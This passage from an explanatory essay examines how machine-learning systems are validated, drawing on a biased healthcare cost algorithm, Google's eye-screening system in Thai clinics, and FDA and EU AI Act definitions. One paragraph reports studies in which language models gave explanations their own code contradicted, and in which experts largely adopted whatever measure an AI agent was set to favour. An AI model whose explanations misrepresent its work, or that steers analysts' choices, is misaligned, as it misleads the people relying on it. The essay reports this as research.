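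### From benefit to need to cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients who join get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This is expensive, so health systems want to offer it to the patients who would benefit most.

Nobody can observe that benefit directly, because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm's developers in turn used cost in place of need. They trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and bills. They left race out of the inputs.

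Cost was a reasonable choice. Insurers record every payment, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Sicker people usually cost more, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Other developers also chose cost. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and his co-authors did not name the product, but *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them, lists Optum's ImpactPro as predicting healthcare costs for this purpose.

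### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital, which gave them the algorithm's scores and inputs and the patients' later bills and medical records. Outsiders rarely get all of this data. The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

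The researchers asked whether the scores were calibrated across the two groups, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. The answer depended on which outcome they looked at.

| Patients with similar scores | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that year, at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Cost that year, in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
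| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Black and white patients with equal scores had costs within 5% of each other, so the algorithm was well calibrated on cost. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

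Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. If each chronic condition led to $9,000 of spending on a white patient and $7,500 on a Black patient, a correct prediction of $36,000 would describe a white patient with 4 conditions or a Black patient with 4.8. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". They suggest several reasons for the gap in spending, including the difficulty poorer patients have in getting to appointments, and distrust between Black patients and doctors.

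To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers ran a simulation. They swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind that figure used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could have known in advance. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, the rise was much smaller. People sometimes misread the figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes it to changing the label from cost to illness.

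### Why more held-out records would not have helped

Held-out validation of this algorithm would compare its predictions with patients' bills. If *X* is the earlier year's claims, *C* the following year's cost and *f* the model, a typical score for *n* held-out patients is

(1/*n*) Σ (*C*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ))²

The patients' health does not appear in this formula. Two hospitals could have identical claims and costs. Everyone at the first might get the care they need, while some patients at the second are sicker than their bills suggest because they couldn't get an appointment. Any given model would get the same score at both, however many records the developer holds out, so the score can't be used to tell the hospitals apart.

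Scoring each group separately would have exposed the spam filter's trouble with Portuguese, but here it would have given reassuring results, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The actuaries' independent evaluation couldn't reveal the fault either, because it also used cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

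A more complex model can make the problem worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained a simple and a complex model to predict cost, using data released by Obermeyer's team. The simple model identified more of the patients with high needs, regardless of how many places the programme had. Extra inputs can help a model predict who will receive care as well as who is ill, and a developer who compares models by their error on cost will count both as improvements.

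Doctors did not correct much of the bias. They made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with a second measure of need. This measure was fairly ordinary, and even the claims that the algorithm used as input contained diagnosis codes. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer evidently had the records it needed to find the problem itself, but someone had to think of making the comparison.

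### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested how much the label mattered. They trained three models on a random two-thirds of their data, changing only what each model predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. On the remaining third, they calculated what share of all costs and illness came from the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

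| The model's label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it had been trained to predict, so a developer would keep the first if they compared the three by total cost, but the last if they compared them by chronic conditions. This comparison also used held-out data, which revealed the difference only because the researchers had included several outcomes and recorded each patient's race. The differences in predictive performance look modest, at most 4.4 percentage points in any column, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last.

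The researchers also worked with the manufacturer, without pay, to change the label in the commercial product. They kept its inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. With the original label, Black patients in the national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With the new label, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers measured success by an aspect of health. Still, the manufacturer could remove most of this disparity without a new kind of model.

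### Better specification or real validation?

Arguably, the researchers only wrote a better specification, replacing cost with a mixture of cost and illness as the basis for ranking patients. Checking the new model against its new label is still verification, and the new label could be wrong too.

A count of chronic conditions, for example, depends on what doctors have diagnosed and written down. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much such records miss. They studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Of the participants whose haemoglobin was low enough to indicate anaemia, 62% had no record of the condition. For diabetes the figure was 19%.

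The team then trained models on different labels to pick out people who should have a blood test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests themselves. For anaemia, the model that best predicted who would be diagnosed in the next five years was the worst of the four at finding people whose blood was already abnormal, so a hospital that compared the models against later diagnoses would have picked the wrong one.

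Developers also can't safely guess which way a label is biased. Jeong and colleagues found that doctors missed anaemia less often in poorer and non-white patients, the opposite of what the hospital study might suggest, and the severity of the anaemia didn't explain the difference. Blood tests aren't a perfect standard either. Some participants with low haemoglobin still had no diagnosis when the project retested them some years later, and only 26% of that group were still in the anaemic range.

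Validation requires evidence about the need that doesn't come from the specification under test, but the measure can be imperfect. The comparison of risk scores with chronic illness provided such evidence, because the manufacturer had specified only that the algorithm should predict cost. That comparison was validation, and it showed that the requirement was invalid. Writing the new label was specification, and testing the new model on held-out data was verification. Engineers would regard all three as ordinary parts of the same job.

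*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is more pessimistic about existing methods. It argues that a conventional evaluation of construct or predictive validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true if the construct is the use of care. But the programme was meant for people who need care, and an evaluator who took need as the construct, in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, would have asked, as the researchers did, whether equally ill people got equal scores.

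Their study does not validate the whole system. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients benefit most, and none of the three labels can be used to test that assumption. Suppose one patient has six chronic conditions that doctors already manage well, and another has only two but keeps missing appointments for dangerous diabetes. A nurse may help the second patient more, but an algorithm that counts conditions will rank the first higher. To learn which patients benefit most, a health system would have to enrol some patients and not others, ideally at random, and compare their outcomes.

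### Label choice since 2019

The study gave health systems a reason to examine their own algorithms. According to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, a University of Chicago initiative founded in November 2019 has helped health systems list the algorithms they use and check them for this fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that can help with such checks. Using 1,024 patients from the hospital data, AEquity identified the least biased of the three labels, though it can compare only the labels it is given.

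Some developers of welfare algorithms now openly discuss the limits of their labels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for predicting homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its label is the use of shelters and similar services, which misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The developers acknowledge this, and they chose a twelve-month period for the label so that it would always include a winter, when homeless people in the county are especially likely to go to a shelter. They warn that a similar label would miss more people in a warmer place.

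KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from tools that take race as an input. Removing race would not have helped here, because the cost algorithm never used it. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) states that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Neither publication establishes how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost.

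Analysts have begun to let language models choose what to predict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs for child welfare, health care and employment. In each case, some people in the records had received help that improved their outcomes, so a program trained on everyone's outcomes would fail to distinguish people who responded well to help from people who didn't need it. One remedy is to train only on people who hadn't received help, provided they are otherwise comparable to those who had.

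Without a hint, the six older models never handled this correctly in child welfare or health care. The five newer ones did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. More than half of the newer models' child-welfare answers mentioned the problem in the explanation but included code that ignored it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, the models were correct at least 99% of the time. But an analyst who can write that prompt has already noticed the problem, and many analysts may accept the model's proposal. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

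## An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

The hospital algorithm failed because its label, cost, was a poor measure of illness. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a much better label, the judgement of eye doctors who had looked at the same photographs. The system matched that label very well, but nurses in Thailand still had trouble using it, for reasons that testing on stored photographs could not have revealed.

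### The 2016 study

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this condition, diabetic retinopathy, if they catch it early, but otherwise it can cause blindness. Screening programmes therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a trained person examines the photographs. Many places where diabetes is common have too few specialists to do this. Google Research announced the system in *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* (2016), saying it was meant to help doctors screen more patients where resources are limited.

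The scientific paper, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), came out at the same time. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues started with 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network, and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. The researchers used 80% of the photographs to fit a neural network and the other 20% to choose its settings, such as when to stop training.

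The network had to detect "referable" disease, meaning retinopathy of at least moderate severity or macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show the swelling well, so the graders used fatty deposits near the centre as a proxy.

The researchers then tested the finished network on two more sets of photographs. The first set had 9,963 photographs, which were taken at EyePACS sites in 2015 and did not overlap with the development data. The second had 1,748 photographs from three French hospitals. Seven or eight specialists graded each photograph, and their majority decision became its label.

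Gulshan and colleagues call these two collections "clinical validation sets". Machine-learning researchers would usually call them test sets, and would use "validation set" for the 20% that Gulshan's team calls the tuning set. Walston and colleagues note that most of Gulshan's team were AI specialists who used the machine-learning terms in other journals and adopted the medical ones for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. A later team that tried to reproduce the study changed the terms back and told readers about the change. The word "clinical" here means that the photographs came from clinics; nobody in the study used the network to care for a patient.

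The paper reports two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of photographs with referable disease that the network flags, and specificity is the share of the others that it does not flag. The network produces a probability, so developers can trade one measure against the other by changing the threshold for flagging. Gulshan and colleagues chose two thresholds using the development data.

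| Threshold and test photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| High specificity, American | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| High specificity, French | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| High sensitivity, American | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| High sensitivity, French | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| High sensitivity, American, with ungradable photographs counted as referrals | 96.7% | 84.0% |

About 8% of the American photographs showed referable disease. Among 1,000 such photographs, the high-sensitivity threshold would flag 78 of the 80 with disease and about 61 of the 920 without it. Missing two cases per 1,000 photographs is a very good result for a screening programme.

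The first four rows of the table cover only photographs that the specialists considered clear enough to grade. This excluded 1,158 of the American photographs, or nearly 12%, but only three of the French ones. In a screening programme, someone has to retake a blurred photograph or send the patient to a doctor, so Gulshan and colleagues also calculated the results with ungradable photographs counted as cases for referral. Specificity then fell to 84%. Of every 100 photographs that the specialists considered clear and free of referable disease, the network would have sent 16 for referral instead of about 7.

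The labels were good but not perfect. On the American photographs that the majority called referable, all eight specialists agreed only 19.6% of the time. The same trained network's measured performance fell by 36% when the researchers scored it against one grade per tuning photograph instead of an average of 4.5 grades. Extra grades on the training photographs made little difference. The researchers recommended putting more of the grading effort into the data used for measurement, because noisy labels there lower a good model's measured performance.

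Gulshan and colleagues ended their paper by calling for research into whether the system was feasible to use in a clinic and whether it would improve care and outcomes. They did not present their results as proof that it would help patients.

### Eleven clinics

Thailand was a natural place to find out because it has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses there used Google's system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about what they expected from the system and how it turned out. A separate study of the system's accuracy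 ran at the same time, with patients who had agreed to take part.

Before the system arrived, nurses took the photographs and emailed them to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The results usually came back one or two weeks later. If a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and had an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to tell whether there was any retinopathy, but not how severe it was. They hoped to learn from the system. Some doctors dismissed the nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues), and several nurses also wanted to use the system's results to back up their judgment.

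The system could return a result within minutes, but it often returned none because its designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality, which might have led to wrong grades. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

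The article attributes the rejections partly to training on high-quality scans. That explanation doesn't fit the 2016 version of the network very well. Graders had assessed the quality of about 70,000 of its development photographs and found a quarter of them less than fully gradable, and Gulshan's team trained the network to recognise such photographs. The threshold for rejection was a design decision that, like the A320's logic at Warsaw, guarded against a dangerous mistake but also withheld the system's help in conditions its users regularly met.

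At first, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The share of patients affected was higher than the share of photographs rejected, because each patient had both eyes photographed. If a fifth of photographs are rejected, 36% of patients will have at least one rejection if the results for the two eyes are unrelated, and 20% will if both photographs are always rejected together. The true figure is probably between the two, since a dim room affects both photographs.

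The extra trip was a burden for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take another day off work. Nurses resented the trip most when they could see no disease in the rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that worry about the cost and travel led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study.

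The system ran on remote computers, so the clinics also depended on their internet connections. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and outages added further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes. Two uploads would take two or three of those minutes, and outages and retakes may explain much of the rest. When the connection failed altogether, some patients had to come back another day.

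In response, the researchers had eye specialists review ungradable photographs together with the patients' medical records, instead of having the clinic refer all these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey and the worry of a possible false alarm. The team also began to hold workshops at future sites, where nurses and specialists designed their own ways of working with the system.

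The system also let nurses recognise a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients didn't much mind whether a person or a computer read their photographs.

The study relied mainly on observation and interviews, so it is better evidence that these problems existed than of how common they were across Thailand. The researchers worked for Google, which made the system and had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating the unfavourable findings, and this gives some reason to trust them.

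### Accuracy in the Thai programme

The parallel study of accuracy, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), appeared two years later. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Each patient got the system's reading and a recommendation during the visit. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every photograph. The researchers scored both the system and the regional specialists against the correct answers, which another group of retina specialists had decided.

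The study looked for vision-threatening retinopathy, a more serious category than the referable disease in the 2016 study, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The system's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

So the system remained accurate on patients in the programme that was meant to use it. This is much stronger evidence than the 2016 test, because the researchers defined the group of patients first and then photographed whoever came. But they excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, and any patients whom nurses had talked out of joining would also be missing.

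The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The published summary doesn't give a separate figure for each reason. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of 4.5 million people and referred the same share, there would be about 850,000 referrals a year. That would be more than 4,000 for each of its retinal specialists, though other ophthalmologists could see many of these patients. Whether a screening system relieves a shortage of specialists depends as much on how many patients it refers as on its sensitivity. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warn that anyone introducing such a system must take workflows and local conditions into account.

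Use of the system has grown a great deal since then. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reported that 200,000 patients had been screened, and Google later reported more than 600,000 screenings. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, reported that the company was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the model had provided over one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, and that patients could get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. Adoption on this scale suggests that clinics have worked around many of the early difficulties, but the screening counts don't show how many people saw a specialist afterwards.

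### What the scores left out

The 2016 scores showed that the network agreed with panels of specialists about clear photographs from two countries. The 2022 study extended this result to patients in Thai clinics and compared the network with the doctors who would otherwise have read the photographs. Without these results, there would have been little point in asking nurses about their internet connection, because a quick and convenient system that missed half the cases would be dangerous.

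Some of the trouble in the clinics was predictable from the earlier data. At the high-specificity threshold, the 2016 network flagged 8.7% of the gradable American photographs, and 23% of all the photographs when ungradable ones were included. Anyone planning a clinic around the system could have seen that poor photographs would account for many of its referrals. They couldn't have predicted the exact rate for Thailand, where the rooms and cameras were different and the software may have been a later version.

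Dim rooms are a distribution shift, like the Portuguese messages that reached the spam filter. The journeys to another clinic are a different problem. When Gulshan and colleagues counted ungradable photographs as referrals, rejecting a photograph was correct if the specialists also considered it ungradable. The score could not include the day's wages that the patient lost. A network could reject exactly the photographs that specialists would, have perfect sensitivity and specificity on this measure, and still send a fifth of patients on a journey that most of them didn't need.

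After specialists began reviewing ungradable photographs, fewer patients travelled unnecessarily, although the network's output for any given photograph was unchanged. Its held-out score would have been the same before and after the change.

The visits to the clinics were validation by engineers' definitions, because they compared the system with what nurses and patients needed where they used it. The two accuracy studies are harder to classify. The 2016 study compared the network's answers with an agreed set of labels, which is close to verification. The 2022 study also compared answers with labels, but in the intended setting and on the intended patients, so it supplied part of the evidence that a validation would need. As with the A320, developers could now turn some of the users' complaints into requirements to verify, for example that the system must accept 95% of photographs taken under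 a clinic's ordinary lighting, or return a result within three minutes on a slow connection.

### How medical papers use the word

Many other teams made the same choice of terms as Gulshan's. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, examined the papers cited in two systematic reviews of deep learning for diagnosis from medical images. Of 306 eligible papers, 105 did not use the word "validation" for any step of development. The researchers sorted the other 201, from 125 journals, by what the word meant in each. They did not count "cross-validation" because it is a fixed term.

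| Meaning of "validation" | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning alone | 118 | 58.7% |
| Testing alone | 74 | 36.8% |
| Both | 9 | 4.5% |

A reader can't tell from the kind of journal whether a paper uses "validation" in the medical or the technical sense. In the survey, 58.8% of papers in medical journals used the word only for tuning, compared with 58.3% of papers in other journals. Papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, were somewhat more likely to use it for testing.

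Kim and colleagues warn that the mixed use of "validation" may inadvertently exaggerate how well these systems perform. A model that scores 95% on its tuning data may do considerably worse on patients from another hospital. A doctor who reads that researchers "validated" the model with 95% accuracy, and takes the word in its everyday sense, will believe that it has already passed the harder test. This is a realistic danger, because 68 of the 201 papers had not tested their models on a held-out dataset. However, the survey measured how authors used the word, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly assess its effect on readers.

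They also doubt that anyone can impose a single usage. Machine-learning researchers use the term in a settled technical sense and everyone else uses it in the ordinary sense, so trying to enforce either "may likely be futile". They would prefer that journals outside machine learning adopt a policy and that authors explain early in each paper what they mean by the term.

Walston and colleagues are more hopeful about a standard. They recommend "training set", "validation set" and "test set", with "tuning set" as an alternative to "validation set" for medical readers. They too want every paper to define its terms, and they cite as a good example a 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that used the machine-learning terms and defined each one in an appendix. "Tuning set" seems the safer of the two options because it avoids the disputed word "validation", which doctors would otherwise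 have to learn in a sense close to the opposite of the one they know.

Reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must include, have moved in the same direction. TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, used the terms "development" and "validation". CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for AI in medical imaging, adopted the machine-learning terms but used "validation or testing" in its final text so that neither group would misread it. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update of TRIPOD, switched to "evaluation". That word suggests less strongly that a model has passed, but it is also vaguer, so a paper still has to state which data the researchers used and what they measured.

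These remedies separate tuning from testing. They were not meant to cover what Beede's team did, and a paper could follow every recommendation about data sets without mentioning whether nurses were able to use the system. When the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to validate their designs, it means something closer to the work in the Thai clinics.

### External validation and patient benefit

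Medical researchers have a stricter test than the ordinary held-out set, called external validation, in which they measure a finished model on patients from a different place or time than the training data. The French photographs in the 2016 study were an external set, because the network had learned from American and Indian ones. Walston and colleagues call a set from another place geographic and a set from another time temporal. Some researchers question whether a later sample from the same hospital is external, but TRIPOD+AI counts it as external.

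The main purpose of testing on external data is to detect shortcuts. Suppose one hospital photographs its sickest patients with a particular camera. A network may learn to recognise the camera instead of the disease, and it will do well on held-out photographs from that hospital because the same pattern holds there. At a hospital that uses the camera for everyone, it will flag healthy people. Laboratory experiments on eye-image models have shown that external data can also separate models that looked equally good on the original data.

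Few researchers test their systems in real clinics. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (Cao, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) summarises several literature reviews. In one, 87% of 152 machine-learning studies had only internal validation. In another, of 81 non-randomised deep-learning studies, nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers collected the data after planning the test, and six took place in a real clinic. Cao and colleagues recommend that authors always write "internal", "external" or "prospective" before "validation", which would remove much of the confusion with little effort.

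External validation still compares answers with labels, but a correct answer helps a patient only if the patient hears the result, gets to a specialist and receives treatment that works. At the sensitivities measured in the Thai study, the system would find 914 of 1,000 people with vision-threatening retinopathy, and the regional specialists would find 848. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of the people referred under the old arrangement get to an appointment, but only 60% of those referred by the system do, because it also refers many people who don't need to go and the queues are long. Then 548 people reach a doctor with the system and 594 without it, even though the system is more accurate. More people could equally reach a doctor with the system, because a nurse who has the result while the patient is still in the room may persuade more of them to go. With 70% attendance, the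 number would be 640.

Programme-wide evaluations get closer to an answer by testing the software together with the people around it. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, taken consecutively so that researchers could not pick out the good photographs. The evaluation found that automated systems could cost-effectively replace the first human grader, with people examining every positive result and a random tenth of the negative ones. But the cost-effectiveness of grading does not directly measure the effect on patients' eyesight.

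*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2020 that the standards for approving medical AI in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients, largely because nobody had yet run the necessary trials. A trial of eye screening could randomly assign clinics to use the system or continue as before, then count how many people in each group received treatment in time and how many lost their sight. The counts would have to include patients who never returned for the second appointment.

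## How regulators define validation

Before a regulator lets a company sell software that the company calls "validated", somebody has to establish what the word means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so in draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, European legislators in the AI Act, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in guidance on machine learning in aviation. They use the word differently:

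| | Data for choosing and tuning a model | Final test on held-out data | Showing that the system suits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Part of "development" | Verification or validation | Validation |
| EU AI Act | Validation data | Testing | Testing for the intended purpose |
| EASA guidance | Validation data set | Verification | Validation of the requirements, then verification of the whole system |

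All three sets of rules require more than a good test score. Suppose a company trains a model that monitors a person's face on video and raises an alarm if the person loses consciousness. It wants to sell the model to hospitals for monitoring patients at risk of collapse, and to aircraft makers for warning one pilot that the other has collapsed. The model classifies one minute of video at a time. On 10,000 held-out clips, it detects 490 of the 500 collapses and raises a false alarm on 95 of the other 9,500. Its sensitivity is therefore 98% and its specificity 99%, better than the eye-screening network achieved at either threshold.

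### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) tells companies what to submit when they ask to market an AI device. It notes that AI developers often use "validation" to mean data curation or model tuning. American device regulations, however, defined it as confirmation by objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA keeps the regulatory meaning and asks companies not to call training or tuning "validation" in their submissions.

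It also defines "development" to include training, tuning and any checks made during tuning, even if the developers call those checks "internal testing". "Test data" means only data used for verification and validation. Under these definitions, the 20% of photographs that Gulshan's team used to choose settings were development data, and their "clinical validation sets" were test data.

The FDA applies the regulatory definition of validation to the evaluation of a model's performance for its intended use, so a score on held-out test data can be part of the evidence for validation, not just verification. Kästner's position is similar, and both require the test to resemble the intended use. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, told a conference that AI algorithms should be validated in the intended use population. If the company's 10,000 clips show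 healthy volunteers sitting upright in an office, they are poor evidence about patients in bed, many of whom will be asleep.

A company also has to validate the design of the whole device. The regulation that the draft quotes required makers to show that a device meets users' needs, and their validation had to include "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions". A production unit is the device as the customer will receive it. For the collapse detector, that means the camera, the software and the alarm, so running stored clips through the model on a developer's computer would not be enough.

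A model that watches video of patients and alerts nurses when one collapses would judge 28,800 minutes of video a day on a ward with 20 beds. At a false alarm rate of 1%, nurses would hear about 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. If one patient a day collapsed, nurses who had learned to ignore the alarm might miss it. The number of false alarms can be calculated from the test score, but finding out how many nurses will tolerate before they stop responding takes a trial with nurses.

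The draft asks for information that would prompt such questions. A company should describe the intended users and their training, where the device will be used, how its output will enter the clinical workflow, and how much it automates compared with current practice. If Google had written such a description for its eye-screening system in Thailand, it would have had to cover what a nurse does after the system rejects a photograph, though the writer might still have overlooked a patient's lost wages.

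The FDA also wants results for subgroups of the intended population, such as patients of different ages or in different kinds of hospital. It warns about data drift, in which the inputs change after the device goes on sale. For example, if a hospital replaces its cameras, the detector could become less accurate without any nurse noticing.

This document is a draft, and FDA guidance consists of non-binding recommendations even when it is final. The draft is on the B-list of the FDA's agenda for final guidance, which covers documents the agency intends to publish as resources permit, and Tarver said that a final version is planned. The AI guidance that the agency finalised in August 2025 is a different document. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that it concerns plans for changing a device after approval.

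The regulation behind the definition changed on 2 February 2026, when a new rule replaced most of the old quality-system requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485. ISO's definition of validation is almost the same as the one in its standard for system life cycles. It is also close to the old American wording, except that it omits "consistently", and FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar as a whole. A company that calls its tuning "validation" is misusing the term under either definition.

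### The EU AI Act

European legislators chose the machine-learning meaning, and the AI Act's definitions of validation data and testing data resemble Ripley's. Article 3 defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune its settings and learning process, among other things to prevent overfitting. Developers may take these data from the training set, using a fixed or variable split, so Mosier's exchange of half-samples would qualify. Testing data are used in an independent evaluation to confirm that the system performs as expected before it goes on the market.

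The Act places most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. The version adopted in 2024 counts medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment before sale, which would probably include the hospital version of the collapse detector.

Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Developers must also take account of the particular geographical or functional setting. They therefore can't simply hold out a random fifth of the data they have. If the company advertises its detector for night-time use on hospital wards, it needs clips from dark rooms.

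The same article addresses a version of the psychologists' criterion problem by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. The makers of the hospital algorithm in Obermeyer's study would have had to state that they were using the cost of care as a measure of the need for care. A reader of the file could then have asked for evidence, although the statement alone would not have shown that the assumption was false. Real collapses are rarely caught on camera, so the company making the collapse detector may have paid volunteers to act them. If so, it would have to state its assumption that an actor's slump represents a faint.

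Article 9, on risk management, addresses fitness for use. It requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. Systems engineers would call this validation, at least if the thresholds reflect what users need, but the Act calls it testing.

The Act also uses "validation" in the other sense. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that includes examination, test and validation procedures before, during and after development. Tuning ends when development does, so "validation" here must mean something wider than it does in Article 3's definition of validation data. The Act does not define this wider meaning.

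The wording probably does little harm, because providers must test for the intended purpose whatever the testing is called. A greater weakness is that Article 9 allows testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. A provider with good stored data could argue that it had tested the collapse detector for its purpose without installing one on a ward. Other provisions partly make up for this. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which is hard to claim for an alarm that goes off every five minutes, and must monitor its performance after sale. European medical-device law separately requires a clinical evaluation.

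The Act affects aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, is writing its own rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The cockpit version of the detector would therefore have to satisfy EASA.

### Learning assurance in aviation

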